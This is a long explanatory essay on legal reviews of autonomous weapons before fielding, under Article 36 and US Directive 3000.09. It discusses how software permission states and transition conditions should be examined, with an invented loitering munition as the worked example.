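# Legal review of autonomous weapons before fielding: engagement rules and permission changes at machine speed

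## What is reviewed and why it happens before fielding

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon, or a new way of using one, before its forces field it. Lawyers often call it an Article 36 review, after the article that sets out the duty in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The reviewer assesses the weapon against the law of war, the international law that governs conduct in armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict). For a rifle or an artillery shell, most of this work concerns the physical object and its effects, and a soldier later chooses what to shoot at.

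With an autonomous weapon, some of that choice is built into its software. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that this definition depends much more on what the operator does than on how sophisticated the machine is. So a radar-guided gun from the 1980s can count as autonomous, while a modern guided missile that a pilot fires at one chosen tank counts as semi-autonomous.

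"Select" also has a narrower meaning than it may seem. According to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), lawyers usually assume that these weapons compare sensor readings with a target profile rather than draw up their own lists of targets. The profile is the pattern of readings that the weapon treats as a target, and people define it beforehand. This matters to the reviewer because part of the decision to attack then exists in writing months or years before any attack.

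The status of software that runs separately from the drone or missile is less settled. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande complain that officials still look for the autonomous weapon in the drone or missile, when the program that assigns targets to many drones may be what actually selects the targets. They want the US definition to cover that program too. A June 2026 presidential memorandum had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and they hoped to influence the update. Whatever the definition, a lawyer who examines only the aircraft will miss the rules of attack if those rules run on another computer.

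### Three rules of the law of war

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. For example, a crew may fire on an army's air-defence radar but not on a civil airport's radar that serves only airliners.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking a radar truck in an empty field raises little difficulty under this rule, but attacking the same truck while it is parked against a crowded apartment block may well be unlawful.

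Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. These steps include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. For example, an officer who has picked up a suspicious radio signal and has a camera drone overhead should look through the camera before ordering a strike.

Sari notes that verification comes before proportionality, since there is nothing to weigh until someone has established that the target is military. An officer can do both before firing in an ordinary strike, but when a weapon finds its own target, nobody knows at launch which vehicle it will find. Sari concludes that the duty to verify cannot be fully met at launch.

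Soldiers also work under rules of engagement, which are orders from a military authority that say when and how they may use force. These rules often permit less than the law does, so a soldier may be barred from firing a lawful weapon at a lawful target.

### A gun that fires by itself

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it works without operator input to search for targets, evaluate threats, track them, fire and assess whether it has destroyed the target.

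A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last three kilometres to the ship in ten seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice the contact, identify it and decide what to do, and the gun would still need time to hit it. Machine speed means operation too fast for a person to assess and stop an individual action before it is complete. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves were defensive ones of this sort. Crews supervised them, and militaries meant them to fire alone only when people would be too slow.

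Phalanx illustrates several terms that a reviewer needs. Its engagement logic is the set of software rules that determine whether, when and what it attacks. These rules concern things that a radar can measure, such as whether a contact is closing on the ship and how fast. An action class is a kind of act that designers can allow or deny to the software, such as searching, tracking or firing. The permission state is the set of action classes that the software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. In manual mode, Phalanx may search and track, but a sailor has to order the shot. In automatic mode, it may also fire without that order.

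A transition condition is whatever must be true for the weapon to move from one permission state to another. On Phalanx, the important condition is simply that a sailor has turned a switch. A lawyer can ask who may order the change to automatic and whether the crew can change back quickly, and expect clear answers.

The engagement logic deserves more suspicion. Suppose the designers set the speed limits so wide that they include a light aircraft approaching the ship. A sailor who misjudged the aircraft would make one mistake on one ship, but the software would repeat the mistake on every ship that carried it whenever the same readings came up, and nobody aboard would have ten seconds to find out why. Before fielding, the designers can correct the error by changing a number and running the tests again. This is the practical case for early review, apart from the legal duty. In US Army practice,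 that duty covers every weapon before it reaches the troops, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

### Oktenli's argument

Newer designs replace the simple switch with software that may drop a permission when sensors fail and restore it when they recover, perhaps several times in one flight, with no sailor involved. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, discussed this problem in an article that the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, published on 19 August 2026.

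He first distinguishes authority from permission. Commanders and operators have legal authority to use force, and a machine has none. But software always has a permission state as a matter of engineering, whether or not anyone has written it down. A program may therefore permit an attack that no commander could lawfully order.

Oktenli gives the example of a munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation while smoke or decoys spoil its view. The software rightly withdraws permission to attack. If a single reading then improves, a carelessly designed system restores full permission at once, even though most of the evidence is still bad. An enemy who can produce that one good reading gains some influence over when the weapon may shoot.

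No lawyer could rule on a permission change as it happens. Oktenli's central claim is that lawyers can work at their ordinary pace if, before anyone uses the weapon, they review both the engagement logic and the transition conditions that will later operate at machine speed. Similarly, he says commanders don't need control of each sensor threshold, but they do need assurance that the weapon cannot regain permission for a class of action unnoticed after the facts behind that permission have changed.

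In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, from June 2026, he explains why he does not trust supervision alone. If a weapon acts by default while a person watches, anything it finishes before that person can intervene is effectively done without authority. "The commander owns the consequence but never owned the decision," he writes. He also wants more than a review on paper when a strike risks irreversible harm, such as a loitering munition attacking near protected civilian infrastructure. A person should have to authorise such a strike, he argues, and the weapon should abort if the authorisation does not arrive in time. Read together, the two articles present advance review as a way to govern the fast decisions that remain after the most dangerous ones are returned to a person.

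The argument holds only if someone has written the conditions down in a form that a lawyer can follow and the weapon behaves as written. People could easily underrate the second requirement.

 

A rule such as "attack only if the camera shows a radar vehicle" is only as good as the software that recognizes the vehicle, but it would be easy to approve the rule because it reads well. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that automatic target recognition got worse rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. According to CSIS, such software has since become routine on drones in Ukraine. A lawyer still cannot read a trained image classifier as she reads a rule, so she depends on tests for that part of the weapon.

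All this is one researcher's proposal, not doctrine, but parts of it match existing US policy. The directive, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, already requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. Oktenli would also require testers to record the permission state over time and lawyers to see what that state depends on.

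Oktenli also has a stake in the idea. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, his research abstract for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lists four US provisional patent applications on ways of controlling what autonomous systems may do. A provisional application secures a filing date, but the patent office does not examine it or grant a patent on it. The abstract also reports 350 simulation runs in which his method produced unsafe actions at a rate of 3.4 per cent, against 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold. These are his own simulations of his own design. In the tests he plans on a small wheeled rover, an unsafe action means a command that exceeds the current limit on speed or turning, which is very different from an unlawful attack.

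### An invented munition

Few weapons are publicly known to work in the way Oktenli has in mind. In 2017, loitering weapons were the only offensive type Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could find and attack targets alone, and people set the flight time, area and target category in advance. Bondar and Mande wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet fielded a drone with complete autonomy, but they wrote later in the same paper that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. In August, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. That claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

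This example uses an invented loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, because a secret weapon would be harder to examine. All figures are illustrative. The drone carries one warhead and is permitted to attack truck-mounted air-defence radars inside a box of 20 by 10 kilometres for 60 minutes. These limits are its mission parameters: the target types, area, duration and number of attacks for one use of the weapon. It has a camera and a receiver that picks up radio emissions. A data link connects it to an operator, but the link can drop. A town lies on the eastern edge of the box.

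The box covers 200 square kilometres, and a truck can cross it in an hour, so a radar that was in open farmland at launch may be among houses when the munition finds it. The two sensors can also give conflicting readings, since a radar crew may switch off the transmitter while the truck remains in plain view, or smoke may hide a truck whose signal is still strong. An hour's flight is slow compared with a ship's gun, but the software can regain permission to attack between one sensor reading and the next.

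| Term | Phalanx | Invented munition |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement logic | Fire at a contact whose course and speed make it a threat to the ship | Dive on an object in the box that matches the profile of a permitted radar |
| Action classes | Search, track, fire | Navigate, search, track, nominate a target, attack |
| A reduced permission state | Search and track only | Everything except attack |
| A condition for regaining the right to fire | A sailor turns the switch to automatic | The software again has a reliable position, among other evidence |

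If jamming disrupts the munition's navigation near the eastern edge of the box, the munition can no longer determine whether the truck on its camera is inside the box or on a street in the town. A sound design would withdraw its permission to attack and leave its other permissions in place. By the standard in Oktenli's June article, a strike that close to protected civilian buildings should require a person's approval even with working navigation, so the munition should not strike while the link is down.

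The reviewer of this munition first establishes who must carry out the review and under which rules, then separates the legal judgments that people can make before an attack from those that must wait. Next, the reviewer examines the engagement logic and the conditions for losing and regaining permission. The reviewer studies past air-defence accidents for clues to which faults to look for, and uses test results to check how closely the weapon follows its rules. The reviewer then considers the limits that commanders must set, writes the opinion, and says which later changes would reopen it.

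## Who must review, when, and against which rules

Whether anyone has to review the invented munition depends first on which country wants to field it. Australia has joined a treaty that requires a legal review of every new weapon. The United States has not joined it but reviews weapons under its own policy. Many other countries appear to review no weapons, whether or not they have joined the treaty.

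### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The drafters left the main terms undefined, and Russell Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) works through them one by one for military software.

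More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were publicly known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, but many parties are probably still in breach.

Customary law would close part of this gap, because it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. That belief is hard to establish for Article 36, because when nearly every state belongs to a treaty, its members' conduct may show only that they are keeping their treaty promises. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. Those who think the duty is customary point to the number of parties and to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which already contained a duty of this kind. But the paradox makes the practice of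 states outside the Protocol very important, and Buchan knows of only two that review their weapons. The United States says it does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to make sure that it uses lawful weapons, but does not call them compulsory.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives a similar duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it. The ICRC reasons that a state can hardly do that if it fields weapons without checking them. Buchan agrees, but he finds this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. The Article 1 duty requires a check before fielding, against the law of war only, whereas Article 36 applies from the time a state first studies a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

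So a state outside the Protocol probably still needs some legal check to field the munition lawfully, but it could wait until the design is finished to involve lawyers. If the software regains permission to attack too easily, it would be better to find that out earlier.

### What counts as a new weapon, means or method

A weapon is an instrument for attacking people or objects, and states generally extend the term to the whole weapon system, but it is hard to decide where that system ends. The Netherlands and Switzerland have jointly proposed that a part belongs to the system if it is integral to the weapon, such as a targeting sensor installed in a missile. The munition's camera, radio receiver and recognition software all belong to the weapon under this test. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system the same way, because identifying a rocket and intercepting it are steps in one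 continuous process.

"Means of warfare" is a wider term that includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. It does not cover software that a ship uses only for navigation. In Buchan's view, it does cover software that proposes targets, even when people make every final decision. A program on an officer's laptop that suggested where to send the munition would need a review too.

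A method is the general way a force uses a weapon, rather than one unit's tactics on one day. High-altitude bombing is a method, and so is sending a swarm of drones. An army that reviewed a munition as a single drone under one operator would therefore have to review a plan to release forty at once.

Buchan counts an existing weapon as new after a material change, such as letting defensive software leave its own network and pursue an intruder. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not qualify. He would also require a fresh review when a state's legal obligations change, which matters because governments are discussing new rules on autonomous weapons. Reviewing software updates in the field raises separate problems, which belong with the discussion of the written opinion.

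Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The early review can be light, but scrutiny should increase as the design becomes more definite. A state that buys the munition abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval.

The article does not say who should conduct the review. A standing committee, an official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it, provided that the reviewer has the legal expertise. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review complex AI, because the engineers who know the system would be hard to reach. The reviewer need not be an engineer, but must understand the weapon well enough to judge its test results.

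Reviewers look first for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon and then turn to the general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. The review covers all international law that binds the state, so a drone that films a town for an hour might raise a privacy question under a human rights treaty. The duty to review does not cover cost, military efficiency or ethics.

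The role of the Martens Clause in the review standard remains in dispute. The clause, which appears in the Protocol and older treaties, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers them. If it were a separate test, a reviewer could reject a weapon because the public finds it abhorrent for a machine to choose whom to kill. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules.

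### The American procedure

American reviewers work from the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. They ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. If the answer to all three is no, they look for legal restrictions on how forces may use that type of weapon.

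The hypothetical munition would pass review quickly. Its warhead is an ordinary explosive charge, it aims at one object, and no treaty that binds the United States bans loitering munitions. A weapon is "inherently indiscriminate" only if nobody could direct it at a military objective in any normal use. A munition that works well over empty desert does not meet that description, even if it would be dangerous beside a town.

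Each service has its own instructions for the review. Army Regulation 27-53 assigns it to the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer. Buchan quotes the regulation's 1979 edition, which limited a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read strictly, that would cover a munition's warhead but not the software that selects its target. The Army replaced that edition in 2019. Buchan adds that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not means and methods of warfare more generally, so a separate program that proposes targets might never be reviewed.

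In the text that the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published with commentary, Directive 3000.09 applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it covers the invented munition. It calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service, three senior officials must also approve the system at each of these points.

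| Step | Who approves | Can the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review, preliminary and then complete | Military lawyers | No |
| Senior review before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes, for urgent military need |
| Senior review before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Yes, for urgent military need |

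A working group that includes the department's General Counsel and its head of operational testing advises the senior officials. The officials weigh policy and risk as well as law, and their approval does not replace the lawyers' opinion. The directive also sets testing rules, which bear on how much evidence is enough.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, but all of them still need the ordinary legal review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that attack objects, not people, in local defence of a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. A similar exemption covers supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Another covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

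The invented munition qualifies for none of these exemptions. It searches for targets over land that may contain civilians, and it may lose its link to its supervising operator. Exempting weapons by role seems sensible for Phalanx-like guns at sea, but a supervised defensive gun with badly written engagement logic would reach its crew without review by the three officials, leaving more for the lawyer to catch.

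Congress has expanded the reporting it requires on this process. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of any waiver.

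All these steps come from the January 2023 version of the directive, which was still the latest in March 2026. In June the White House ordered an update, due by the end of September, so anyone preparing a review should first check which version is in force.

### Two parties to the Protocol

Australia and Britain are both bound by Article 36 and have published enough about their reviews to compare them. Australia's 2024 guide, as Buchan quotes it, allows a reviewer to find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations". Under that wording, the reviewer of the munition could approve it for open country but require a commander's approval for any flight path near the town. Australia also plans to review autonomous weapons at every stage from first idea to service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this much, because only a material change makes a weapon new.

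Britain reviews equipment it buys even if another country's forces already use it and have reviewed it. In 2016 it told other states that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. Under its manual, reviewers also consider how the law may develop, which makes sense for a weapon that may take ten years to build.

On paper, these procedures require more of the lawyer than the American manual's three questions do. But these documents contain no obvious counterpart, for either country, to the American rule that named senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Outsiders cannot compare the results because the legal opinions are normally secret.

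### Unlawful in itself, or unlawful in use

A review's usefulness depends mostly on how much of the weapon's behaviour the lawyer examines. A narrow review covers only whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, and the American manual's three questions are close to this model. A broad review also covers whether the weapon's functions can follow the targeting rules when it is used as its owners expect.

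There is a reasonable case for the narrow review. The law of war places duties on people and states. Under the American manual, the rules on distinction and proportionality bind the person who attacks with an autonomous weapon, and nobody can expect the weapon itself to make legal judgments. Whether a particular strike is proportionate depends on who is near the target that day, which a lawyer reviewing the weapon three years earlier cannot know. A legal opinion that claimed to settle the question in advance might lead a commander to think that little legal judgment remained. Narrow questions are also easier to answer consistently, and they avoid delaying a useful weapon while lawyers speculate about everywhere it might be used.

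Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", so a review that looks only for weapons unlawful in all circumstances is incomplete. This omission does little harm with a rifle, because a trained soldier will apply the targeting rules. But if the reviewer of an autonomous weapon doesn't examine its engagement logic, quite possibly no lawyer ever will.

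Suppose the munition's software restores permission to attack after one good camera image, while its position is still uncertain. The weapon would still pass all three American questions, because the warhead is unchanged and the weapon remains usable in a desert. In a broad review, the reviewer would ask what happens at the eastern edge of the box, where an error of a few hundred metres puts the truck in the town. The reviewer could then send the software back or forbid its use there.

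Buchan favours a version of the broad review that leaves the final judgment to commanders. His example is an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that reliably tells soldiers from civilians at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer should give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle can comply with the law. If the engineers cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer might restrict it to defence, confine it to stable surroundings or require direct human control throughout. If those limits are not enough, the state should not field it.

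This seems the better reading of Article 36, and the only one that makes review very useful for a weapon like the munition. It also answers the strongest objection to broad review, since the lawyer does not have to predict the outcome of each strike. For instance, the duty to verify targets must still be met around the time of attack, and the lawyer can ask whether the weapon leaves anyone able to meet it.

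Even a careful review may miss targeting software. Israel has used Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel to identify buildings and other structures as military targets. Where's Daddy? tracks marked people to their homes. In each case, human operators decide whether to attack. Buchan classes all three as means of warfare that need a review.

Lavender could easily pass a narrow legal review that covered only the software and its written procedure. The program produces names and injures nobody by itself, and analysts can check each name before anyone acts on it. Gospel could pass for the same reasons. The unlawful use would come later, if analysts approved names without properly checking them or officers bombed a full apartment block to kill one low-ranking fighter.

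Buchan would make approval of Where's Daddy? conditional. Because the system exists to find people at home, he sees a clear risk of excessive civilian harm in its ordinary use. He would require commanders to assess the expected harm before each attack and to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition. These conditions would give commanders clear warning and investigators a standard to hold them to, but commanders could still ignore them. A condition built into software is harder to ignore, which is one advantage the invented munition has over a list of names on a screen.

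### The text from Geneva

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries. The elements do not bind any state, but they are the closest thing to an agreed international position on how to review autonomous weapons.

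Paragraph 25 describes such a system as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the group's chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also explained that a system falls within the description if people give it a category of targets and it chooses which objects in that category to attack. The invented munition works this way.

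Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording, "operating together", is looser, although the chair said the meaning was the same. In a network, a sensor may find the target, a computer may confirm it and another machine may fire, and the combination may change between attacks. Read literally, the new wording could bring sensors and software under Article 36 merely because they might contribute to an autonomous attack. Sari is not sure that anyone intended this. It would help reviewers by covering the target-assigning programs that CSIS complained about, but it would leave the scope of the review unclear.

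The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has the clearest wording on legal review, though the version of 18 December 2025 is a draft, not the final text. Its provision that states should conduct legal reviews closely follows the wording of Article 36, and it encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily. States should also review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

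Delegates were still arguing about these passages in the last week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the British delegate asking for "material impact", a standard more familiar to people who review weapons. Ukraine's delegate wanted to keep a separate duty to review modifications. He said that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews while some parties have none, and called review an emerging standard. The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said the draft now used "material" throughout and took better account of states' differing obligations.

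The final passage on reviews, paragraph 37, uses "must" where the December draft had "should". Hours before the adoption, Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated that each state would conduct reviews only according to its own existing obligations. It also denied that "must" made the duty customary law. On that understanding, the new wording does not require a state to review the munition if it had no duty to do so in August.

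The December draft also contained a duty not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair removed that paragraph in September because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and he feared "should" would weaken existing law. Austria, Brazil and several others regretted its removal. The paragraph would have stated what follows when a weapon fails its review.

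The December draft's most relevant provision for a weapon that changes its own permissions is that states should ensure a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters "without human intervention", including by learning during the mission. Under this provision, the munition's software could not, on its own, extend its box by five kilometres to follow a truck or learn to accept a new kind of vehicle as a target.

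It is much less clear whether the passage covers the loss and return of permission to attack. A munition that regains permission within its original area and time window has arguably changed no mission parameter. Türkiye stated for the record that the final version, paragraph 36D, does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person authorized beforehand. The international text therefore gives a reviewer some help against software that rewrites its mission, but almost no help when software resumes attacking on weak evidence. The reviewer has to find that fault by examining the transition conditions.

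Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the September text understated the progress made but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty. The convention's review conference, which works by consensus, did not agree in November to begin negotiations. Jurist, a legal news service, reported on 22 November 2026 that the United States, Russia and others had blocked a mandate for a binding treaty. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and left open whether it will be legally binding. For now, reviewers have to work from Article 36, where it applies, and from national rules.

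## Which legal judgments can be made before an attack

A reviewer can answer some legal questions about the hypothetical munition before it is built, but others must wait until it detects a possible target. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective now and will still be one next year if the war continues, but nobody can know that far ahead whether civilians will be near it when it is attacked. The reviewer therefore sorts the questions by when they can first be answered, then asks what could make each answer out of date.

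During design, engineers and lawyers decide what kinds of object the weapon may attack and which sensor readings identify them. During mission planning, a commander's staff use maps and recent intelligence to choose the weapon, the area and the hour. At activation, someone switches on the weapon's ability to attack by itself, which may be the last time a person can influence the attack. At the attack, the weapon has found a particular object and is about to strike it. Activation and attack can be an hour apart for the munition, whereas they happen almost together for a soldier with a rifle.

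| Legal question about the munition | Earliest moment for an answer | What could make the answer wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Is an enemy air-defence radar a military objective? | Design | Very little while the war lasts |
| Which readings identify one, and how close must the match be? | Design | New equipment, decoys, a civilian radar with a similar signal |
| Are the box and the hour acceptable, given the town? | Mission planning | The front moves, or people flee along a road through the box |
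| Does the plan still fit the facts? | Activation | Anything that happens in the next 60 minutes |
| Is this truck such a radar, and who is near it? | Attack | A change in the seconds before impact |

Lawyers disagree mostly about the last row, and in particular about whether the law allows software to answer those questions.

### Four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four activities. Information gathering means collecting evidence about the object and its surroundings. Reliability assessment means deciding how far to trust that evidence. Legal characterization means deciding whether the object is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully strike. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the evidence and the legal conclusion are about.

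In an ordinary air strike, different people may do each of these. A reconnaissance drone photographs a radar truck at a farm, and an analyst checks that the picture is recent and the truck is not a decoy. A lawyer agrees that the truck is a lawful target. That evening the pilot must make sure the vehicle in her sights is the radar truck and not a grain lorry that has taken its place. NATO calls this last step positive identification, and Sari thinks the duty is complete only when someone or something has made that check. He points out that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals require the attacker to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved list.

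He bases his argument on the treaty's wording, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". He takes this to mean particular people or things. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He finds the same approach in the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, where the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

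At activation, the munition has not yet found a truck, so nobody can carry out individuation. For this reason, Sari holds that nobody can complete the duty at launch.

Sari also shows how little states agree on the certainty that verification requires. Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United States asks for an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks the right level depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. A pilot can adjust the level during an attack, but someone has to choose it beforehand for the munition, so a reviewer should ask who chose it and for which surroundings.

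### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari applies this division to two arrangements modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition that flies to a set area and searches for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile radars and dives at the source if it finds a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People complete the legal characterization before launch, when they decide which radars belong in the library and how closely a signal must match. After launch, the weapon gathers information, assesses it and selects the individual radar.

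The machine has little left to judge, for two reasons. It recognizes a target by its hostile emission, which also defines the category that people approved. It also attacks as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to keep track of a chosen vehicle while other traffic passes.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognize targets through a camera. In standard use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns each bomb a specific one. Sari imagines a more autonomous use, in which the weapon searches an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled guns at unknown positions. It ranks what it finds, divides its attack among the targets and tracks each one until impact. It relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its target selection is only as reliable as the match between the two. Sari warns that if the weapon could also adjust its own target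 profile, it would be hard to say whether it was still applying a human legal judgment or making a new one.

The invented munition has a receiver that works much like the Harpy's and a camera that works much like the SPICE-250's. If it loses permission to attack when a radar stops transmitting and regains it because the camera shows a likely truck, the legal category has not changed, but the weapon now identifies its target less directly. A reviewer who approved attacks on radars that the receiver had identified has not approved attacks on trucks that only the camera has recognized. The reviewer needs to determine separately how the munition verifies a target for each combination of evidence that can restore permission.

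### Whether a person must make the judgment

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon acts without human intervention once activated, people must make that determination beforehand. A commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and compares this to mines, where the rules apply from the moment a soldier lays one.

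The ICRC accepts that nobody can make these legal judgments before an attack for a weapon with wide freedom. It would therefore limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A hotel, by contrast, becomes a military objective when troops move in and may stop being one when they leave, so a judgment about it can become outdated while the weapon is in flight. In August 2026, the ICRC again asked states to write this restriction into a treaty.

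Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reads the rules on precautions as requiring an analysis without saying that a human must perform it. He expects that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. He notes that states have never agreed that the law requires human judgment in each targeting decision. He also cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not become an end in itself.

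This does not defeat Sari's conclusion that somebody or something still has to identify the individual target after launch. Jensen's claim is about who or what may do so, and Sari largely agrees with him on that. Both disagree with the ICRC. Sari argues that if only people may make legal judgments, and nobody can identify the individual target before launch, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not.

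The ICRC offers a partial solution. If the area holds no civilians and nothing in it except enemy radars could trigger the weapon, a commander can be confident about every possible strike without knowing which radar will be hit. The weapon still has to recognize the radar, but doing so involves little legal judgment. This solution works much less well in the ICRC's own example of ordinary trucks that soldiers have borrowed, because fleeing civilians may be driving the same model. For the hypothetical munition, the dispute therefore matters less over the farmland than near the town.

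In reply to the related objection that software only compares numbers and never makes legal judgments, Sari argues that the comparison can't be neatly separated from the law. A machine that matches a signal to a library at a set level of confidence is doing part of what the duty to verify requires. If it holds fire below that level, it also gives effect to the rule that protects civilians and civilian objects in case of doubt. The harder problem, which Jensen takes from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, is that a learning system needs precise labels, while the law's terms may be vague on purpose. Engineers can label thousands of recordings as "radar" or "not radar", but it's hard to see how they would label thousands of attacks as "excessive" or "not excessive" when experienced lawyers would disagree about many of them.

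The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. On this view, a commander could not defend the omission by arguing that nothing more was feasible once the munition had been launched. This seems right, because otherwise an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons that nobody can recall. Sari says that if a human can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to verify requires that human's involvement, other things being equal. He would let the machine do all of the verification only if it is good enough at it, human involvement would sacrifice too much military advantage, and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

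How long an early judgment remains valid is less clear than either side's argument may suggest. In a 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by Sari, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac left this question open, along with how far ahead a commander may make the assessments and whether anyone must update them after activation. A reviewer cannot settle these questions, but can recommend a mission short enough that they rarely matter.

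### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the machines follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of war allows a soldier to attack a lawful target but does not oblige him to. They recall George Orwell's account of declining to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench while holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been legal. A weapon that strikes whatever fits its profile allows no such restraint, and many such weapons might always use all the force the law permits.

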